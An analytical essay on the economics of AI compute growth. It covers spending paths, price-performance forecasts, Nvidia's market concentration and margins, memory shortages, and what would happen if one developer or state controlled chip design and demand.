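People first argued widely about the role of spending in 2018, when OpenAI published "AI and Compute". It found that the computing power used in the largest AI projects had grown about 11-fold a year since 2012, doubling every 3.5 months. The forum post *On AI and Compute* (2019) summarises two replies by researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Ryan Carey pointed out that computing per dollar was growing four to 12 times more slowly, so the trend depended mainly on companies spending more. Ben Garfinkel thought the analysis was bad news for future progress because recent advances had needed far more computing than people had realised.

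The post concluded that even companies as large as Google and Amazon could sustain the trend for only about two and a half more years. It estimated that a project on the trend line would cost about $700 million in late 2019, and assumed that money for AI would have to come from other research.

Carey was right that money was driving the growth, and the pace since 2020 has been well below 11-fold a year. But the limit on spending was far higher than he expected. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone. Carey's post compared AI projects to research budgets, but companies later financed data centres as investments that would bring in revenue. Today's forecasts of a spending limit could be wrong for a similar reason.

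### Three paths for spending

A hypothetical example shows how much growth in computing power depends on spending. Companies spend $1 trillion on AI hardware in the first year, and spending had been growing 70% a year before that. Price-performance grows 40% a year regardless of spending, and each chip runs for five years.

| Spending over the next five years | Yearly spending at the end | Computing bought per year, compared with the first year | Computing in use, compared with the first year |
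|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 70% a year | $14.2 trillion | 76× | 76× |
| Stays level | $1 trillion | 5.4× | 9× |
| Falls by half, then stays level | $0.5 trillion | 2.7× | 4.5× |

If spending stays level, the computing power in use still grows ninefold. Most of the chips in use at the start are at most a few years old, but companies bought far fewer of them than they later buy each year, and new chips provide more computing power per dollar. An end to spending growth would therefore sharply slow the growth of AI compute but not stop it. Even if spending fell by half, companies would end up with several times as much computing power as before.

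The first path soon becomes implausible. Epoch AI notes that $1 trillion is already almost 1% of the world's yearly output, so $14 trillion would be roughly 14%. Companies could spend that much only if AI made the economy grow far faster than it does now.

Financial analysts expect something closer to the second path. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows investment by the large data-centre companies rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If price-performance grew 40% a year, the computing power these companies buy would grow about 56% a year from 2026 to 2030. But analysts have recently underestimated spending. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

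### Whether AI investment is commercial competition

Some of this spending is commercial. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power, and a company that runs out of chips can lose customers to the others. Google devotes about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI. By outside estimates, Meta was using about half of its chips in mid-2025 for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. A company could invest in either use without believing that AI will soon become much more capable.

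A developer that buys chips to train a more capable model is making a targeted investment, usually in part because a rival with a better model may take its customers. This rivalry among AI developers could sustain spending on chips even if one company made all of them, so heavy AI spending is weak evidence that competition among chip makers drives growth in computing power.

Rivalry between AI developers also gives them a reason to keep buying. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running language models at a given level of performance on science, mathematics and programming tests fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Prices fell only slightly more slowly for open-weight models, whose sellers have little room for a high margin because anyone can download and run them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed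 about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

Technical progress therefore seems to explain more of the fall than shrinking margins do, although Gundlach and colleagues suspected that competition caused a sudden drop among mid-level models. The effect on a developer is much the same as in Kurzweil's speech recognition business. A model that customers pay well for this year will be worth a fraction as much next year. To maintain its revenue, the developer has to offer a better model or sell much more usage of the old one, and both require computing power.

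### What AI sales could pay for in 2026

Companies are investing far more in data centres than they earn from AI. FactSet (2026) expected Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest more than $690 billion in the 2026 financial year, not all of it in AI. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year, up 123%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic's annualised sales rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Adding these revenue figures together would count some money twice, because AI developers pay cloud companies out of their revenue.

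Comparing one year's investment with one year's sales makes the gap look too large, since a data centre earns money for years. Equipment that costs $700 billion and lasts five years has to earn $140 billion a year, after electricity and staff costs, to break even. But each further year of investment at that level adds another $140 billion, so by the fifth year companies need $700 billion a year. AI sales would have to keep growing for years to justify current spending, even if spending never rose again.

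Sales already pay for some of the demand for computing. Anthropic's compute bill reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, while its sales, at $45 billion a year, would bring in about $11 billion a quarter. Hourly GPU rental prices also rose by about 30% in the first few months of 2026, which suggests that customers wanted more computing than cloud companies could supply. But part of that demand came from developers spending investors' money on research, so high rental prices don't prove that AI users are paying for all the computing.

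Other spending depends on sales that don't exist yet. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025 and forecast internally that it would have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. It would have to attract far more paying customers, or offer them far more valuable models, to cover the cost.

Chips bought as a bet on future capability can later be used to serve customers. xAI used its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own models, then agreed in 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic needed the capacity for its customers. If a developer fails, its hardware can still be used, provided that other developers are growing.

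Much of the money has come from the profits of older businesses such as advertising, software and online shopping, rather than from AI customers or outside investors. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI found that the five companies' investment was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before they invest any of it, was growing about 23%. Investment was on course to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's cash left over after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion within a year. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon borrowed by selling bonds.

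The companies can keep spending after that point, but they will need lenders and shareholders to agree with their plans. According to S&P Global (2026), an investment boom turns when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy might want to keep investing even then, as Thiel's hypothetical investor in the singularity would, but a company that has to borrow the money can't ignore its lenders' opinion for long.

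Current AI sales are probably too low to justify most of the investment planned for 2026, so much of it rests on expected growth. Chip makers such as Fairchild also spent ahead of demand, so that alone doesn't make it targeted investment. The spending is more clearly targeted when it would pay off only if AI gained new abilities. Published accounts don't separate this part from ordinary expansion.

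### Forecasts that extend a trend

Many forecasters assume that computing per dollar will keep improving regardless of what happens to spending. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years until it approached a limit, and she forecast spending separately. Epoch AI also treated hardware progress as separate from spending when it calculated the longest worthwhile training run, assuming that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year.

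This approach is simple and has some support from the long record of falling prices. It also implies that an AI crash would not affect chip progress. That might be true if sales of phones, PCs and ordinary servers could fund the next generation of chips on their own, but it is harder to believe now that AI has become, over the past decade, the main source of funding for new accelerators.

### Forecasts that make progress depend on research

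Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made hardware progress depend on research in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He was trying to estimate how quickly AI would go from doing a small part of human work to doing nearly all of it. Leaving out delays and physical limits, the main hardware equation has this form:

H = k × Rʳ

H is the computing speed that a dollar buys, R is all the research done so far, and k is a constant. The most important parameter, r, is the number of times H doubles when R doubles.

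The main evidence for r comes from the history of Moore's law. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is about 4.2 doublings. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21.5 times over the same 43 years. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about five. Cumulative research and yearly research grow at about the same rate when both grow exponentially, so using either one gives a similar r.

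With r = 5, research that grows 7% a year produces price-performance growth of about 40% a year, because 1.07⁵ ≈ 1.40. That matches the rate in the spending example, so the equation can show how the three paths change when chip research rises and falls with AI spending. At 7% growth, cumulative research equals about 15 years of work at the current level. If yearly research then stays level for five years, the total rises from 15 to 20 years of work, and price-performance improves by a factor of (20/15)⁵, or about 4.2, compared with 5.4 if research had kept growing.

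Level spending therefore harms chip progress less than it may seem to, at least for the first few years. Halving spending does more harm, because cumulative research then rises only from 15 to 17.5, and price-performance improves about 2.2 times. Since companies are also spending half as much, the computing they buy each year ends up only about 8% higher than at the start, compared with 2.7 times higher in the table.

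For the first path, the equation gives an absurd result: if research grew 70% a year along with spending, price-performance would improve about 300-fold in five years. Companies couldn't train engineers that quickly, and many of the new ones would duplicate each other's work. Spending on AI chips grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025 without a comparable jump in price-performance, although new designs take years to reach the market. An r of five may describe the effects of steady research growth reasonably well but predict those of a sudden boom poorly.

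The evidence for r has the same weakness as the evidence for Wright's law, because research grew so steadily that the data can't separate its effect from the passage of time. In some periods, transistor counts also improved faster than price-performance, so r would be lower if it were measured by price-performance, which is what buyers care about.

Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, adds a decision about how much to invest. Money can go to more chips, better chip designs or better software, and investors in the model spend more when they expect AI to produce more. The model therefore calculates spending on chips, which a simple trend forecast has to assume. But it also assumes investors know how valuable future AI will be, and in its early results the best choice was to spend trillions of dollars immediately, far more than companies were spending. Real investors may have been too cautious,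 or the model may have treated an uncertain return as too certain.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if AI systems did the research themselves. It distinguishes better AI software from two ways AI could increase the supply of computing: designing better chips and manufacturing equipment, or running factories and robots that make more chips. Each would provide more computing for AI systems, which could then do more of the same work.

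In the equation above, an r of five means that doubling cumulative research raises computing per dollar 32-fold. If AI systems did all the chip research, the same budget would then pay for 32 times as much research, so the next doubling would take much less time. In this simplified case, progress keeps accelerating whenever r is above one, until chips approach physical limits.

The estimate of r is based on past research by people who also had laboratories, test wafers and factories. AI could do the thinking faster and still have to wait for an experiment to finish or a machine to arrive. Companies also have to manufacture a better chip before anyone can use it. Forethought's scenario depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much companies can speed up the rest. Neither can be determined from past data on research spending.

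### The forecast slowdown after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, Vladimir Nesov argues that AI developers can't keep increasing their spending at the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes an enormous commercial success by then. He estimates that the compute of the largest training systems is growing 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2028, or about 2,000-fold in six years. If spending then stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year. Another 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 and a half years:

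ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6

Nesov therefore expects developers to need until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth. He also expects them to run short of natural text for training at about the same time, and doubts that current methods of training models to reason can make up for the shortage.

Epoch AI notes that the leading developers use a rising share of the world's chips. Once they use most of them, it argues, increasing their computing power fourfold a year would require companies to more than double their investment every year. Starting from $1 trillion, this would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop, since chips would keep improving and developers could train new models with the computing power they already had.

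Critics in the forum discussion questioned how sharp the slowdown would be. One guessed that the industry could increase chip output 1.3-fold a year and the speed of a given area of chip 1.2-fold. Total compute would then grow about 1.56-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. Nesov reached the same date by assuming that spending would grow slowly, though he thought a crash and recovery more likely than smooth growth. These are guesses, but analysts' forecasts for the large data-centre companies imply almost the same rate.

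Chip makers might also accept lower profit margins when demand weakens. That would make computing cheaper, but only once. Even if this cut the cost of a training system by 60%, the gain would equal less than three years of progress at 1.4-fold a year.

A more serious objection is that Nesov's forecast is too optimistic about hardware. If spending on chips stops growing, money for chip research may stop growing too, and price-performance would no longer improve 1.4-fold a year. Judging by the evidence from Moore's law, one critic went too far in thinking that gains could fall close to zero. With r = 5 and research held level, computing per dollar would still improve about 4.2-fold in the first five years, then more slowly. After 20 years the improvement would be about 70-fold, compared with more than 800-fold at 1.4-fold a year. Sales of phones and other products could reduce the loss, and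 some research funded by the current boom may not reach customers until the 2030s.

Construction times could slow growth even if money remained plentiful. Epoch AI has argued that larger data centres take longer to build and that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Its example was Meta's Hyperion data centre, expected to be completed in late 2029 or 2030. But Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre. Construction has so far been less of an obstacle than that argument suggested, although companies can't keep shortening the work indefinitely by spending more.

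Nesov's forecast depends most on his condition about commercial success. AI sales have grown very fast since he wrote it, and Anthropic's more than tripled in one quarter. Continued growth could delay the slowdown past 2029. The slowdown would still have to come eventually unless AI sped up the whole economy, because spending that grows 70% a year would rise from $1 trillion to about the world's present output in less than nine years.

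## The AI chip market today: concentration, margins and shortages

Nvidia receives most of the money that companies spend on AI chips. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice the figure a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so goods that sold for $100 cost it about $25 to produce. If growth in computing power depended on competition among chip makers, Nvidia's dominance should have slowed it. But chips and memory are also scarce at the moment, which raises prices whether or not the seller has rivals.

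### Concentration from lithography to data centres

Many companies try to design a better chip than Nvidia's, but most use the same suppliers. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. TSMC took about 70% of the world's foundry revenue in late 2025. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and SK Hynix is Nvidia's main supplier.

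Chip design is very concentrated, though less so than lithography. According to Epoch AI estimates reported by Hindustan Times, Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the computing power that the major designers shipped between April and June 2026, Google for 25.4%, Amazon for 4.6%, AMD for 4.1% and Huawei for 3.2%. Regulators often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a complete monopoly scores 10,000. These shares give a score of about 4,600, and the American merger guidelines of 2023 classify any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

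There are also few large buyers. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in its latest quarter, or 56% of its data-centre sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The article's growth rates imply that their share was about 69% a year earlier.

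Nvidia's customer base therefore seems to be getting broader, although The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* describes its sales as increasingly dependent on a few companies. Both could be true, because some of the smaller cloud companies that buy from Nvidia rent their chips to the same large technology companies and AI developers.

Nvidia also helps some of its customers finance their purchases. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, $105 billion of which supports a data centre in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Broadcom has backed $30 billion of the $35 billion needed for TPUs that Anthropic will lease. Part of the demand for AI chips now depends on the sellers' financial backing.

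### Why estimates of Nvidia's share run from 28% to 90%

Published figures for Nvidia's share differ mostly because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Period | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power shipped (Epoch AI) | April–June 2026 | 62.5% |
| Spending on AI chips (calculated from Epoch AI's prices) | October–December 2025 | 80% |
| AI chip revenue (JPMorgan) | 2023–2025 | 83% |
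| Accelerator market (Mint) | August 2026 | Roughly 90% |
| Capacity in AI developers' announced agreements (JPMorgan, revised) | 2026 and later | 28% |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power by comparing each chip's top speed at 8-bit calculation with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Many of these estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia's chips and least confident in those for Amazon's.

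Nvidia has a larger share of spending than of computing power because its chips cost more per unit of computing power. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia received about 80% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 and supplied about 73% of the computing power. Google's TPU v6e accounted for less than 3% of spending and almost 7% of computing power.

Mint's August 2026 figure of roughly 90% for Nvidia's market share probably covers only chips that designers sell to other companies. Leaving Google and Amazon out of Epoch AI's 2026 estimates raises Nvidia's share from 62.5% to 90%. A company that wants to buy accelerators and run them itself faces a market close to this one, though Google has begun to sell some of its chips, and the company could instead rent chips from Google or Amazon.

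The lowest estimate of Nvidia's share comes from Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset & Wealth Management, who added up the computing agreements that leading AI developers have announced. NDTV Profit reported that Nvidia's share of these was 39%, compared with more than 80% in 2023–2025. According to Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026), a revised version of Cembalest's report lowered the share to 28%, or 12.1 of about 44 gigawatts. Custom chips made with Broadcom accounted for 10 gigawatts, AMD for 8, Amazon for 7 and Google for 6.

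Nvidia's share of over 80% is a share of past revenue, while its 28% is a share of the electrical capacity that a few developers plan to use, so the two figures do not show a decline. Two data centres with the same power supply can do very different amounts of computing, and some of the announced ones may never open. The agreements show that large buyers want several suppliers, but not how much each supplier will deliver.

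### Comparing chips by price

On paper, Google's chips are much better value than Nvidia's. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, when an H100 cost about $26,000.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Cost of as much performance as one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $14,800 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | $11,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $5,900 |
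| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $4,400 |

Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at their sale price and Google's at roughly what Google pays for them. On that basis, a dollar spent on the TPU v6e appears to buy 2.5 times as much computing as a dollar spent on the GB300. If Google sold the TPU for about 2.5 times what it pays, it would earn a gross margin of 60%, and buyers would get about as much computing per dollar as they do from the GB300.

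If the GB300 earned Nvidia's average margin of 75%, it would cost a quarter of its price to produce. Its performance per dollar of production cost would then be about 9.3 times that of an H100 at its sale price. This is only a rough estimate, since the GB300's margin may differ from the average. It is higher than the TPU's 5.9, although the TPU's cost includes its manufacturing partner's profit. Still, the calculation suggests that Google's advantage comes mainly from not paying Nvidia's margin rather than from a better design.

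Top speed also doesn't account for memory. The TPU v6e has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and the GB300 has 288, so a large model has to be spread over many more TPUs than GB300s, and the TPUs then spend time exchanging data. The right comparison for a buyer is the cost of finishing a particular job, which can be lower on either chip.

### What a lower margin would change

Since Nvidia's margin is so large, cutting it would make computing much cheaper. The relationship is:

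price = cost / (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $10,000 to produce sells for $40,000 at a 75% margin. At a 50% margin it sells for $20,000, so price-performance doubles. At Epoch AI's trend of 49% a year, engineers would need about 1.7 years to achieve the same gain:

ln(2) / ln(1.49) ≈ 1.7

After the cut, price-performance would grow only as fast as the technology improved. If Nvidia spread the same cut over four years, price-performance would grow about 77% a year instead of 49%, and growth would return to 49% once the margin stopped falling. Margins therefore affect the growth rate only while they are changing. Even cutting the margin to zero, which would leave Nvidia unable to pay its engineers, would raise price-performance only as much as about 3.5 years of technical progress.

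Mint puts Nvidia's margin about 20 points above those of its nearest rivals. If competition brought Nvidia's margin down to 55%, the price would fall by 44%, which equals about a year and a half of progress. Buyers of whole data centres would gain less, because they also pay for servers, buildings and power equipment. If chips make up half the cost of a data centre, halving their price lowers the total by a quarter, equal to about nine months of progress.

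Margins have widened during the AI boom. Nvidia's rose from about 57% in its financial year to January 2023 to 75% two years later. If costs had stayed the same, that would have raised prices by about 70%. The true effect was probably smaller, because data-centre products became a larger part of Nvidia's sales and because it had written off unsold stock in the earlier year. Price-performance has still improved since 2023, so the underlying technology may have improved faster than price-performance has.

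Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in its next quarter. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia is paying more for components while honouring prices it had already agreed with customers, so the fall is not a sign of competition. Goods that sell for $100 would cost about $28.50 to produce, up from about $25. Nvidia plans to charge more in its next financial year and expects the margin to recover to 72–73%.

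Nvidia's costs also include its suppliers' profits. TSMC's gross margin was about 60% in 2025, and ASML's was about 53%. If Nvidia lost its market power, buyers would still pay for TSMC's margin.

### Rivals and customers' own chips

Nvidia's competitors now have large AI chip businesses. Mint reported in August that Broadcom expected to sell $56 billion of AI chips in 2026, and that Amazon's chip business would have yearly revenue of more than $25 billion if it stood alone. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and has agreed to use up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips. According to Jon Peddie Research, about 150 companies are working on more than 200 AI chip designs.

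Some of these chips are approaching Nvidia's performance or surpassing it for particular jobs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel had narrowed Nvidia's lead in top speed by 2025, but not enough to shift the market. Cembalest cites an Epoch AI model in which AMD's MI455X outperforms the other chips at inference (running a trained AI model to answer requests). Epoch AI's model accounts for memory and communication between chips, but its results are estimates rather than test measurements.

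Cembalest also cites a comparison by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that Google's TPUs produced more text per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 at most speeds. The result covers one Chinese open-weight model and depends on SemiAnalysis's cost assumptions.

Chip makers' own claims, including Nvidia's, deserve more caution because the companies choose which tests to publish. Mint reports that OpenAI says its new custom chip, Jalapeno, beat Nvidia's current chips in testing, but nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed this.

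Besides matching Nvidia's performance, a rival has to contend with the many programs that rely on Nvidia's CUDA software. Cembalest reports that one leading AI developer used to need six to twelve months to get models running on AMD's chips and can now do it in three days, because its own AI model does most of the engineering. The developer is unnamed, and its engineers are probably better at this than most. If other companies can do the same, though, AI will have weakened one of Nvidia's main protections. Anna Wu of Floodlines Research thinks moving work away from Nvidia is still slow and costly, according to Hindustan Times.

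Rivals may also have led Nvidia to release chips more often. It used to release a new generation of data-centre chips about every two years and now launches new products every year. AMD announced a yearly schedule at about the same time, in 2024. But Nvidia would have had a reason to speed up even without AMD. When TSMC can supply only a limited number of wafers, a design that is twice as fast lets Nvidia sell twice as much computing from the same wafers. Its growing revenue also paid for more engineers. Competition and investment could both explain the faster schedule.

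An effect on prices is harder to find. Some of Nvidia's biggest customers learned in 2026 that its servers would cost over 15% more in many cases, according to Mint's August report. Amazon has its own chips but still plans to buy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years. On Nvidia's November earnings call, an analyst asked whether the company would accept lower margins to defend its share against custom chips, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, didn't answer directly.

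The shortage probably explains why rivals haven't pushed prices down. When every designer can sell all the chips it can get made, a sale by AMD doesn't mean a lost sale for Nvidia. Price competition should become much stronger if supply catches up with demand.

Nvidia's high margin also encourages its customers to become competitors. Suppose a cloud company can design a custom AI chip for $500 million and then have it made for $5,000 per H100's worth of performance. The GB300 costs about $11,200 for the same performance, so the custom chip saves money once the company needs more than about 81,000 H100s' worth. If Nvidia halved its price, that threshold would rise to more than 830,000 H100s' worth. Only the largest buyers can threaten to make their own chips today, and Nvidia could discourage many of them by charging less.

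So far, custom AI chips have given Google and Amazon cheaper computing without making Nvidia's chips cheaper for everyone else. That could change as Google sells more TPUs. Sales of TPU systems contributed to Google Cloud's 103% revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026).

### Memory shortages and other buyers

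AI demand has made memory much more expensive, including for people who don't use AI. The same companies make high-bandwidth memory and the ordinary memory in PCs and phones, using similar silicon. But a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. If a manufacturer moves 10% of its ordinary-memory wafers to high-bandwidth memory, it makes 10% less ordinary memory and gains only about a third as many gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory as it loses.

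Samsung raised its price for a 32-gigabyte module of ordinary memory from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November. The extra $90 would add 11% to the price of an $800 computer without making its processor any faster. In December Micron said it would stop selling memory directly to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger customers, especially those building AI data centres.

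The shortage lasted into 2026. Over two quarters, Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion and then to $390 billion, mainly because of long-term contracts for memory. About $203 billion of this falls in the financial year ending in January 2028. Nvidia may also pay some suppliers in advance so they can expand.

Nvidia's large orders get it better terms than its rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* reports SemiAnalysis's estimates that in 2027 Nvidia might pay SK Hynix $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit for the next generation of high-bandwidth memory, while AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google would pay $3.70 to $4.10. At the midpoints of those ranges, the memory for a chip with 288 gigabytes would cost Nvidia about $7,300 and a rival about $9,000. A competitor with an equally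 good design would therefore have higher costs, and might not get enough memory at any price.

People who rent AI chips are paying more too. According to Observer, Kress said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, and that rental prices for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. Computers normally get cheaper as they age, but the Hopper renewals show that a rush of spending can make computing more expensive for a while.

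Kress also said that the price of using AI models had fallen by nearly 60% since May. This price can fall while hardware prices rise if better software lets each chip handle many more requests, or if the companies running the models accept lower profits. Users of AI services may therefore hardly notice the shortage, while a university that rents chips for its own research pays the full increase.

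High memory prices may eventually fall because they give manufacturers the money and incentive to build more factories. Long-term contracts like Nvidia's also reduce the risk of building too many. However, new factories take years to build, and chip makers have misjudged demand before. If AI spending falls just as the factories open, PC and phone makers could get unusually cheap memory, as buyers did when chip prices crashed in the mid-1980s.

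Scientists who need 64-bit precision may also get a chip better suited to their work. In November 2026 Nvidia announced a separate version of its Rubin chip for scientific simulations. It expects to release the chip in 2028, six years after 64-bit speed peaked in its main data-centre chips.

### The argument for leaving concentration alone

In a 2025 paper for the International Center for Law & Economics, Brian Albrecht, Geoffrey Manne, David Teece and Mario Zúñiga defended the chip industry's concentration. They relied on the Center's argument that a leader can lose its position with each new generation, as Intel did. On this view, the prospect of high profits persuades companies to risk tens of billions of dollars on a new process, and regulators who reduced those profits could slow progress.

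The Center accepts corporate donations, and Google has been a donor. Google benefits from lenient antitrust policy in general, but it is also a TSMC customer and would like cheaper manufacturing, so its interest in this question isn't obvious.

This argument works best for manufacturing. TSMC has kept introducing new processes while holding most of the market. Its customers include some of the richest companies in the world, and they would help a rival if TSMC stopped improving. Carl Shapiro's answer to such arguments is that the chance of winning or losing sales drives a leader to innovate. That chance depends on who else could make the product. Only Samsung and Intel are still trying to match TSMC's best processes on a large scale, and only ASML sells EUV machines. Intel's decline shows that a leader can fall, but it doesn't show that TSMC will face a challenger as strong as the one Intel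 faced.

The argument is weaker for Nvidia. Designing an accelerator costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but that is small compared with the market and many companies can afford it, so development costs can't explain why one designer has most of the sales. Nvidia's software, early lead, access to scarce supplies and chip quality are better explanations.

Nvidia's accounts also suggest that it does not need its present margin to pay for research. In its latest quarter, it spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. The products it sold cost about $29 billion to make. If it had charged half as much for them, its margin would have been 50% and its revenue about $58 billion, leaving roughly $20 billion after production costs and operating expenses.

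Nvidia's large profits may also have helped computing power grow. Investors might have put less money into Nvidia and its competitors in earlier years if they hadn't expected such large profits. Nvidia also uses some of its profits to help suppliers and customers expand. SemiAnalysis thinks that Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers may be less willing to build new capacity without assurances like those Nvidia has given them. Many small buyers might have had trouble organising that much investment. But these assurances also reserve much of the supply for Nvidia, so they can keep rivals small even as they enlarge the market.

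### If one developer or state controlled both chips and demand

No AI developer is close to controlling both the design of AI chips and the demand for them. Google comes nearest. It designs its own chips, develops leading models and, according to Epoch AI, held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025. But its TPUs made up only about a quarter of the computing power shipped in spring 2026. Google also buys chips from Nvidia and depends on Broadcom and TSMC to get its own made.

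If one developer designed all AI chips and used nearly all of them, its computing would immediately get cheaper because it would no longer pay another company's profit on the design. If it had been paying a 75% margin, the price of its chips would drop to a quarter of what it was, a large but one-time gain. Economists call the extra cost in the original arrangement double marginalisation, meaning that two companies with market power each add a markup to the same product.

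The developer would still have a reason to improve its chips, because it would pay less for the computing it needs. An ordinary monopolist, by contrast, has to consider that a new chip will replace sales of the old one. If the developer spends $100 billion a year on hardware, a design that is 49% better per dollar gives it the same computing for $67 billion. The $33 billion annual saving is almost as much as Nvidia's total annual operating expenses at the latest rate.

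That incentive depends on the developer still wanting $100 billion of computing. AI developers buy so many chips partly to keep up with each other, so a developer without rivals might train new models less often. If it needed only $20 billion of hardware a year, the same improvement would save it $6.6 billion, and much of today's chip research would no longer be worth paying for. Losing competition among AI developers could therefore slow chip progress more than losing competition among chip makers. However, a developer that expected enormous benefits from more capable AI might keep spending even without rivals.

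A single developer might also choose the wrong chip design, as DARPA and Japan's industry ministry did in the 1980s, and nobody else would have a better one ready. When Intel had manufacturing problems, customers could buy from AMD instead.

The developer could keep its newest chips and sell only old ones, or none. Its total compute might then grow quickly while other people could buy no more compute per dollar than before. But if it refused to sell, it would lose revenue from outside customers, which helps pay for new designs and factories. That may be one reason Google has started selling its TPUs.

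A state could get similar control by buying most of the chips, licensing their use or owning the designers. It could pay for research whose cost no company would expect to recover, and it might keep investing because it feared other states, as AI developers fear one another. Its success would probably depend on whether it kept several companies competing for its orders, as the American missile programmes did and Soviet ministries mostly didn't.

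The state would still depend on others if it controlled design and demand but not manufacturing. ASML is in the Netherlands, TSMC is mostly in Taiwan, and SK Hynix and Samsung are in South Korea. One government can restrict another country's access to chips, as the United States already does through export rules. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China in its latest forecast. Huawei supplied only 3.2% of the computing power shipped in spring 2026, even though it has a large home market where it faces less competition from Nvidia.

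If one developer or state designed the chips and was the only large buyer, it could also decide to stop developing new ones, and nobody else would have both the ability to build a replacement and the money to pay for it. Today, if Nvidia cancelled its next chip, Google, Amazon and AMD would sell more of theirs, and buyers would pay them to design better ones.
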